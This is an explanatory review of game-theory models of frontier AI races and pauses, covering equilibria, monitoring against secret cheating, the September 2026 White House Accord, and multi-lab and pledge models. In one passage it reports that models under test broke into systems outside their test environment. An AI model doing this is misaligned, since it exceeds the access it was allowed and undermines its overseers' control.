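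Suppose the hazard is again 1 and each company thinks the other is 8.3% likely to be rational. If the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units, rational companies can stop together, since waiting for proof would take too long. If the lag is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait for proof, but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to ruin. If the lag is below 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so the companies can avoid ruin by having one stop first and the other follow.

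In this example, the problem arises only if the probability that a rival is rational lies between about 7% and 12%. At higher probabilities, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the plan to stop together breaks down. Below about 5%, even instant news cannot prevent a race to ruin. The finding is therefore a weak argument against monitoring in general, and a better one against monitoring that is good enough to encourage waiting but too slow to protect the company that stops first.

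The standoff in "Racing to Ruin" is also relevant to conditional offers that require verification, such as Anthropic's in June 2026. If every company takes such a condition to mean it can wait until the others have demonstrably stopped, none of them will stop. Setting a common date avoids this, provided that each company stops on that date without waiting for proof that the others have.

### More than two companies

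If companies can observe each other perfectly, the threshold also limits a race among any number of them. When one stops, the others see it, and the same reasoning applies to those that remain until the last one prefers to stop. But adding companies can raise the threshold. If five equal companies competed in the contest described above, each would have a smaller share and more customers to win, so the gain from advancing would be 1.1 instead of 0.8. The threshold would rise from 3.47 to 4.26, and the chance of a disaster before reaching it would rise from 78% to 89%.

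Doubts about rivals also add up, because one company that never stops is enough to keep the danger going. If a company thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to be rational, it should put the chance that all four are rational at only about 66%, assuming they are independent.

Each company has a further reason to wait if one company stopping would lead all the others to stop. Levin describes penguins standing at the edge of the water until one jumps in and finds out whether there are sharks. In his version, each player knows only its own stakes, and when one concedes, all the others win. A player with four rivals then waits four times as long as it would with one rival and the same stakes. Fudenberg and Koh's results on lags and trust cover only two companies, so it is unclear how far they apply to a larger race.

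The assumption that only the leader's technology matters is also important. If each active company adds to the hazard, one company stopping makes it safer for its rival to continue. If a lone racer in the original contest creates half the hazard of two, the upper limit that Fudenberg and Koh derive for this case is 5.20. If both companies raced that far, the chance of a disaster along the way would be 97%.

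### A hazard that nobody knows

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies don't know when the disaster will come, but they agree on its probability at every level of technology. Real developers have no agreed probability, and they may treat the lack of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.

In a variant of the contest, there is an even chance that the technology is harmless, and otherwise the hazard is 0.2e^(0.4t) as before. A company that reaches 3.47 without a disaster should put the probability that the technology is dangerous at only 18%, so its estimate of the current hazard is 0.15 instead of 0.8. That estimate never rises above 0.17, while the gain from advancing is always at least 0.3. Neither company would ever stop, so ruin is certain if the technology is dangerous.

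Uncertainty can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study when companies deploy AI that may be unsafe. Some rush to gain the advantage of being first, but others may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Companies don't have this reason to delay when everyone already knows how dangerous the AI is.

### Stops that do not last

The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. This fits a disaster during training better than one caused by systems already in use. Fudenberg and Koh work out what happens if the hazard instead stays at the level it had when the last company stopped. A company level with a stopped rival should then stop when

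g(t) ≤ λ′(t) / (r + λ(t)),

where λ′(t) is the rate at which the hazard is growing. The size of the existing hazard no longer counts in favour of stopping, because the company faces it either way. A higher hazard actually encourages racing, since a company that will probably be ruined anyway has less to protect. In the contest with β = 0.3 and γ = 1, the right-hand side never reaches 0.4, while g is 0.8. However dangerous the technology became, a company whose rival had just stopped at its own level would always want to go further.

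The least realistic assumption is probably that stops are permanent. A company that pauses keeps its researchers, code and chips, so it can start again when it likes. The argument that two companies never pass the threshold then fails, because it relies on a stopped rival staying where it is. Threats to resume could keep a race going past 3.47, but they could also persuade both companies to stop well before it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this second possibility with companies that can change speed at any time.

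## "Cooperating against Catastrophe": pausing held in place by the threat of renewed racing

A company that can restart after a pause can threaten to do so if its rival breaks a promise. Game theorists usually study such threats in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice again and again.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example, with T = 70, R = 60, P = 38.5 and S = 7 in each round. Each follows the grim trigger strategy, pausing until the other company races and then racing forever. A company that cheats gains 10 in that round (70 − 60) and loses 21.5 in every later round (60 − 38.5).

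Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the current one. It covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Pausing forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Here the threshold is 10/31.5, or about 0.32, so the threat works even if each company thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of another round. A milder threat, to race for one round and then go back to pausing, works when δ is at least 0.47.

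These thresholds assume that each company is sure its rival will follow the same strategy. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyzes the case where they are unsure. If a company thinks its rival is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to race from the start, the threshold in this example rises to 0.66. The sucker's payoff, S, now matters because the company may pause in the first round while its rival races. Andres assumes that communication makes each player more confident in the other, but not certain. If a promise raised a company's confidence to 80%, the threshold would fall to 0.45. Both companies racing forever is also an equilibrium, so the threat makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee it.

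The threat also works only if another round might follow. If both companies know which round is the last, they will race in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to pause in the round before, so they race in that one too, and so on back to the first round. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies how a stake that players lose by cheating can restore cooperation. The stake must be at least as large as the gain from cheating in the final round, which is 10 here, regardless of how long the game lasts or how patient the players are.

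### When one defection wins the race

A race to superintelligence might end because somebody wins it. *Why I think pause is impossible*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this possibility defeats any pause that depends on repeated play. At some level of capability, a company's or country's lead would start to reinforce itself, and its rivals would have to give up. A player that reached this level in secret would end the game before anyone could punish it. In the example, that player would get 70 a round forever instead of 60, and no discount factor makes 60 the better choice.

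The threat can still work if the rival might notice cheating in time. Suppose the four numbers now describe final outcomes. A side that cheats undetected wins and gets T, while a side caught in time ends up in an even race worth P. If the chance of being caught in time is c, cheating is worth (1 − c)T + cP on average, so pausing is at least as good when c ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same fraction as before, so the chance of being caught must be at least 32%.

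Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses this reasoning to model a pause agreed between two countries. Its illustrative payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0, S = 0.6) also require a detection chance of about 32%. Gan points out that cheating would still succeed 68% of the time at that level, so monitoring good enough to deter cheating may be much too weak to protect anyone if deterrence fails.

The time available for detection also shrinks during the pause Gan models. He assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. After two years of pausing, it would need only 5.74 months. Catching a cheat sooner takes more monitoring, and in his main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries would gain from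 cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

The LessWrong post claims that no monitoring could reliably distinguish a secret race from ordinary research, but Gan's result shows that deterrence does not require that much reliability. The post's argument also assumes that winning the race is worthwhile. One commenter objected that the AI itself might win, in which case the cheat would lose along with everyone else. The author replied that this makes the prize a lottery, but that a pause would still tempt the most reckless players to cheat. Root found that decisive weapons and repeated play both made his model of the United States and China less stable.

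### Companies that can change speed at any time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh study a race that is also dangerous for a company that cheats. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

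There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the leader pulls further ahead of safety. Two companies at the threshold can therefore avoid all risk by pacing, which here means advancing at exactly speed g. If they are above it, a pause doesn't end the danger until safety catches up.

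A company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, so both earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at rate r. Starting level at the safety threshold, and measured in multiples of current profit, the two main outcomes are worth

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
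both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing together is then worth 0.40, and racing together is worth 0.3448. The numbers are only illustrative. A unit of time is long, since profit one unit from now is worth about 5% of profit today.

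### Three levels of danger

Whether companies pace or race depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this, both would rather race. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the extra profit growth a company gets by racing when its rival doesn't change course. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

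Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two companies and the safety threshold. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and companies that are level cannot pace forever along the threshold in any equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not.

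The cutoffs match the two-by-two games. Suppose the hazard is constant and each company, starting level at the threshold, must choose between racing and pacing once and for all. With pacing in the place of pausing, the example's numbers give these payoffs:

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game | Equilibria when companies can change speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing |
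| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance game | Pacing |

The threat of renewed racing matters most in the middle row, where a company would like to race while its rival paces. With a grim trigger, both companies pace until one races, and then both race forever. Each sees the other's speed immediately, so a company that cheats gets P immediately, with no time at T. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that always races.

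Even above the upper cutoff, two companies that are level may both race, because neither can lower the hazard by slowing down alone. Strategies that depend on past behaviour might support some restraint below the lower cutoff, despite the "racing only" result there. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out only if the companies discount the future heavily enough. In the example, that would require r + λ to be more than 5, but it is below 3.5.

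Cooperation between the companies can endanger everyone else. When r + λ is less than α and the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, the companies can take turns racing in equilibrium. Each accepts a period of falling behind because its own turn will come, and both earn more than they would by pacing, even though they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. Under other conditions, including a safety threshold that rises at more than half of racing speed, Fudenberg and Koh derive a limit on the chance of disaster by any given date that holds in every equilibrium. The limit exists because a company can always pause and count on its rival's wish to survive.

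### A leader that slows down alone

In the main example, suppose the leader is at the safety threshold with capability 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of this to the leader depends on what the follower does next.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader races from the start | 0.3448 |
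| The leader paces until the follower catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| The leader paces until the follower catches up, then both pace | 0.3699 |

If the follower will race forever, a leader that slows down gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and would have done better to race. So a leader that promises to slow down unconditionally will want to break its promise if the follower doesn't respond. The same slowdown is worth making if the follower will pace once it catches up.

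The follower's promise about what it will do after catching up is therefore the more important one. The leader should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to join it. Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies to this promise, since a follower that intends to keep racing also gains if the leader slows down. Between the cutoffs, a follower that is sure the leader will keep pacing has a reason to keep its word, but below the lower cutoff it has none.

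The larger the lead, the more confident the leader must be that the follower will join. If the leader is 0.20 ahead instead of 0.10, it needs to think the follower is at least 48% likely to join. If it is more than 0.29 ahead, it will race even if it is certain that the follower would pace after catching up, because it would lose too much by waiting. With a lead of 0.29, it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival.

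Companies that delay too long may also become unwilling to pause. If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as capability passes the threshold, two equally capable companies will stop and wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two racing companies cover that distance in 0.12 units of time, with an 11% chance of disaster along the way. Beyond that point, both would rather race forever than wait. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, they can be roughly ten times as far above the threshold and still prefer to wait.

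### Faster safety work, patience and greater danger

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if g is 0.05, since the lower cutoff is then 0.95. If g is 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If g is 0.7, the upper cutoff falls to 0.6 and pacing is the only equilibrium.

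The effect is weaker when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold. Faster safety work then also makes racing less dangerous, because racers pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the overall effect still favours pacing, but it may not be enough to prevent racing. With the example's other numbers unchanged, if the hazard rises by less than 2 for each unit of distance, the companies will race however close g gets to 1. If it rises by between 2 and 4, racing always remains an equilibrium, though not the only one.

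Patience helps when the danger builds up over time, because a patient company cares more about the high hazards late in the race. Lowering the discount rate in the main example from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is constant, patience makes no difference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience matters because punishment comes one round after the defection.

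A greater hazard at every distance also favours pacing. In other models too, the benefits of coordination depend heavily on how much danger is assumed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where labs compete for a prize, coordination lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the chance at full speed is 75%, but by 21 points if it is 25%.

### Internal models that rivals cannot see

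So far each company can see its rival's most advanced work. Real companies develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between development and deployment. Rivals learn about a model only when the company deploys it, and the model creates no profit or risk until then.

A company can now race for L units of time before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival will respond by racing, but the cheat keeps its lead until disaster strikes. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, cheating is worth

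0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

This value is 0.3448 with no lag and approaches 0.4167 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.40, so it can be sustained only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units.

This is the grim-trigger condition again, with the lag as the length of a round. The payoffs are T = 0.4167 for racing undetected forever, R = 0.40 for pacing together, and P = 0.3448 for racing together. Pacing can be sustained as long as the discount factor over the lag, e^(−2.4L), is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.23.

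The longest lag depends strongly on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Chance of disaster from running that hazard for as long as the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 42% |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag | – |

When the hazard is at least 1.0, a company prefers to pace even if its rival would never respond to cheating, so secrecy doesn't matter. For pacing to hold at a hazard of 0.6, the companies need to learn about each other's internal models quickly. Both companies racing is an equilibrium at every hazard level, however long that learning takes.

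In "Racing to Ruin", faster news could sometimes make ruin more likely. In "Cooperating against Catastrophe", a shorter lag in news never makes pacing harder to sustain, which gives companies a reason to let others see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, inside each company.

The assumption that a model has no effect before deployment is doubtful. If an internal model could cause a disaster, secret racing would be more dangerous for the company that cheats, and therefore less tempting. But if the company uses its hidden models to speed up its research, it will build a larger lead during the lag than the formula predicts.

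### Companies that are not alike

The two companies in the model can start at different levels, but they have the same top speed and earn profits in the same way. The follower always races until it catches up, since its progress raises its profit without adding to the hazard. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that a laggard that cannot win might as well stop and lower the risk of an AI takeover, and that the leader may then stop too. The argument holds only if the laggard's pause makes the leader's race less dangerous, perhaps by relieving the pressure to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out that effect.

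Models also differ on whether a large lead helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that is too far ahead refuses to wait. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a strong leader may pause whatever its rival does. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which a laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is within a certain range.

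Equality between companies can make cheating harder to deter if monitoring is imperfect. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, companies that are level avoid this problem because they notice cheating immediately.

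### A safety threshold that nobody can measure

Both companies in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is and that staying below it is completely safe, whereas real developers know neither. Suppose two companies pace along their best estimate of the threshold, and that if the estimate is too high, pacing exposes them to the same constant hazard of 0.9 as racing. If they never learn whether it is too high, pacing together is still better than racing together as long as the chance of error is below about 52%. The agreement can therefore survive considerable doubt about the threshold, provided both companies have the same doubts.

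If the companies' estimates differ, one may believe it is pacing while the other thinks its rival has started to race. Under a grim trigger, that misunderstanding would start a permanent race. The model has no false alarms, but if they happened at any steady rate, the companies would eventually race. Disaster would then be certain to follow if the hazard is constant. A more forgiving strategy, such as racing only until the rival returns to the agreed speed, would reduce this danger but also punish real cheating less.

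### What a disaster costs the companies

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs each company only its future profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. As in "Racing to Ruin", if companies consider a disaster twice as bad as losing all future profits, the effect is the same as doubling the hazard. A constant hazard of 0.3 then has the same effect as one of 0.6, which is enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

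The adjustment can also go the other way. A company that expected to keep half its value after a disaster, perhaps because the government would rescue it, would treat a hazard of 0.9 as 0.45, and pacing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Caring more about disaster makes a company more willing to match a rival's restraint, but it may not make the company slow down first. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may race even when they expect to lose from it, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm in the same model can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower uses the leader's slowdown to catch up, and only then decides whether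 to slow down too.

The model also understates what slowing down costs companies, because it leaves out debts and the direct costs of development. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which commit it for years ahead. A bill that a company must pay at any speed does not by itself favour racing, but it does if the company needs fast growth to pay it, because pacing could then bankrupt the company even if its rival kept every promise.

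## The White House Accord of September 2026 and races among several companies

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six American technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the accord's name means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies that day to adopt the new term. The accord covers more companies than Fudenberg and Koh's two-company models, and a third economist has since tested it in a model of a race among three companies.

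Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

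The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. A company's duties do not depend on what its rivals do, so the accord is not a conditional pause commitment. Its wording is also weak. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove a breach of them. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set safety standards, though they also describe themselves, more firmly, as "committed to doing this".

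Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and quoted Zuckerberg describing it as a start. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

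The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed on December 3 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then. These commitments improve on "should" because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but a company that misses the deadline still risks only embarrassment.

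### Three laboratories and one prize

Li Gan, who built the two-country pause model in the previous section, also modeled competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* follows three laboratories through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power again doubles every six months, whatever the labs do.

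Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some danger, but in Gan's main case the added knowledge outweighs this, so delay lowers the risk. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its chances. If the labs arrive after t₁, t₂ and t₃ months, the first lab wins with probability

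e^(−κt₁) / (e^(−κt₁) + e^(−κt₂) + e^(−κt₃)).

With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard when all three labs take one month longer. Discounting lowers value by 0.25% for each month of delay. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint value would slow them down as long as V exceeded 0.25%. The prize would not affect the rule, since one of the labs wins it in any case.

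A lab that decides alone weighs delay differently. If only it takes a month longer, the hazard falls by V/3, because the other two labs are as dangerous as before. That reduction protects all three labs, but it counts only the benefit to itself. It also bears the full 0.25% cost of waiting and loses about 2.5% of its expected value through worse odds of winning the prize. It will therefore accept the delay only if

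V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%,

which means that V must be at least about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold for the common rule. For N labs, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which is one half here.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
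| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, and speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is nearly a pause. The labs finish after 69 months only because their computing power has grown about 2,900 times by then. A 4.1% chance of catastrophe is also possible under a common rule, but only if the labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety.

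These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ so that the labs in the model would do exactly that. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for labs to race at this speed, but not why they would.

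If the race instead carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months. A racing lab accepts a month's delay once V reaches 1.7%, about seven times the threshold for the common rule. The same race also arises when the prize has much less influence. In Gan's refitted model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by only about 1.1. If the risk is below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing power into capability research even if speed did not improve their chances of winning the prize.

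Gan's finding that the prize drives most of the race also depends on how the prize's effect is measured. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab already counted all the damage its own research does, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of these two figures is 65%, and that average falls to 44% when the race carries a 25% risk.

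More labs make the race faster because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. This result assumes that the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which had up to five labs.

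### One company that keeps its word

If one of the three labs pledges to use only 0.06% of its computing power for capability research and its rivals pledge nothing, the rivals still cut their own share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three kept to the 0.06% limit.

The rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of the prize, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from extra speed. This response depends on a large prize. If the prize were smaller, rivals would react to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

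The lab that keeps the pledge has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Gan's formulas give the following approximate payoffs, in multiples of what a surviving lab is worth without the prize:

| What happens | Payoff to the lab |
|---|---|
| It breaks the pledge and the other two keep it (T) | 2.7 |
| All three keep the pledge (R) | 1.6 |
| All three race (P) | 0.5 |
| It keeps the pledge and the other two race (S) | 0.4 |

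This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary pledge on speed would fail even if all three labs signed it. A lab would gain most from a modest breach. If it raised its capability research to about 4% of its computing power, it would finish almost three years before the others, at much less risk than if it raced at full speed. Such a breach might also be harder to notice.

In Gan's model, labs choose their speeds once, so they cannot punish a breach by racing again. In "Cooperating against Catastrophe", the threat of that punishment keeps labs pacing. Gan's result applies best to pledges that a lab could break without the others noticing or responding.

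### What audits can do

Gan applied his model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. The accord could still make the race safer. If it led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%.

In the model, the risk would fall further if the labs did not respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. They also speed up if audits make safety research 25% more productive, so the risk falls from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach at an unchanged speed.

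The first of these reactions is probably too strong. A lab that spends 75% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety has none left to serve customers. The labs in Gan's model accept this because the model assigns no value to revenue earned during the takeoff, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI need that revenue to cover their costs.

The model also leaves out the most direct benefit of an audit, that an evaluator may find a dangerous fault before the company releases its AI system. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test got into systems outside the test environment, and the accord's controls cover this problem. These controls could prevent accidents even if they did not slow development.

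Audits could also support a later promise to pause by showing rivals what each company is doing internally. The accord does little to help with this, because a company need not publish its audit results and a board committee that learns of a breach has no duty to tell the other signatories.

In Gan's model, the labs would also slow down if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, a short delay before publication would restore part of the advantage of moving fast, and foreign developers could use the findings too.

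### A rival outside the accord

No Chinese developer signed the accord. According to the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that imposed the common rule on its own labs would soon lose its lead to a foreign rival. Gan calculated that if the leading country's labs used only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, a follower six months behind would overtake them after 13.6 months. The leading labs would have to use at least 0.85% to stay ahead until the end of the takeoff. The safest constant share that keeps the lead is about 2.5%, with a 57% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% when both countries race. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

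An agreement between the two countries could do much better, but growing computing power shortens the time available to respond to a secret advance from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. The initial 12 months is twice the follower's six-month lag because the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

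The limit of 18.9 months in the previous section comes from two conditions on monitoring. Suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and that a cheat needs w months to catch up. The chance that it escapes discovery is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − P) / (R − P)].

Each country will pay for monitoring only if the cost is no more than its gain from cooperation, R − P. If k is the cost per unit of m, this requires

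m ≤ (R − P) / k.

With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0) and k = 27, m must be at least 0.383/w and at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months.

The agreement can last longer if the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify that it does. Pausing together then becomes safer, which raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting by comparison, and both countries are willing to spend more on preventing it. A catch-up time of 5.4 months is now enough, so cooperation can last until month 25.5.

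| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
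| The countries are level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

Companies are often closer to each other in AI development than the United States and China are, so the rows for evenly matched countries are a warning for them. If a short lead is enough to win, no affordable amount of monitoring will keep them in the agreement.

Gan's illustrative payoffs include a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, but in his simulation of the 75% scenario, the risk is 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With those risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the race has become safe enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

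In the 25% scenario, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain less by cooperating. They would stop paying for monitoring after 0.1 months, or after 5.3 months if monitoring cost half as much. Greater danger therefore gives countries a stronger reason to pause together, but it can also make them unwilling to punish a country that cheats.

The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6, after the planned pause had ended. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

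### A pledge with a penalty

An older model adds a penalty that only signatories can incur. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a population of developers that race one another and tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most. Each developer can either work safely or take risks. Taking risks lets it advance s times as fast, but with probability p it loses everything.

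When the prize for winning is much larger than other income, the payoffs, as a proportion of the prize per round of safe development, are

T = s(1 − p), R = 1/2, P = s(1 − p)/2 and S = 0.

If risk-takers are 1.5 times as fast and p is 50%, the payoffs are 0.75, 0.5, 0.375 and 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At this speed, developers as a group do better by working safely when p is above 33%. But risk-taking tends to spread through the population whenever p is below 78%, because a safe developer does badly against a fast one.

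Punishing all risk-takers would solve the problem when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33% it would do harm, because fast development would be better for everybody. Han and colleagues therefore proposed that developers choose whether to sign a pledge, and that their peers or an institution punish only those who sign and then break it. They found that this led to good outcomes at every level of risk.

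In the numerical example, a developer gains 0.25 by breaking its pledge while its rival keeps to it. A penalty of more than 0.25 prevents this if every breach is discovered, but the penalty must exceed 0.5 if half of all breaches go unnoticed. The penalty does not give developers a reason to sign. If signatories worked safely whatever the others did, a developer could refuse to sign and collect T without penalty. Signing is worthwhile if the pledge binds only when the rival has also signed, because two signatories get 0.5 each, while two risk-takers get 0.375 each. Pledges that take effect only once a minimum number of developers have signed apply the same idea to larger groups.

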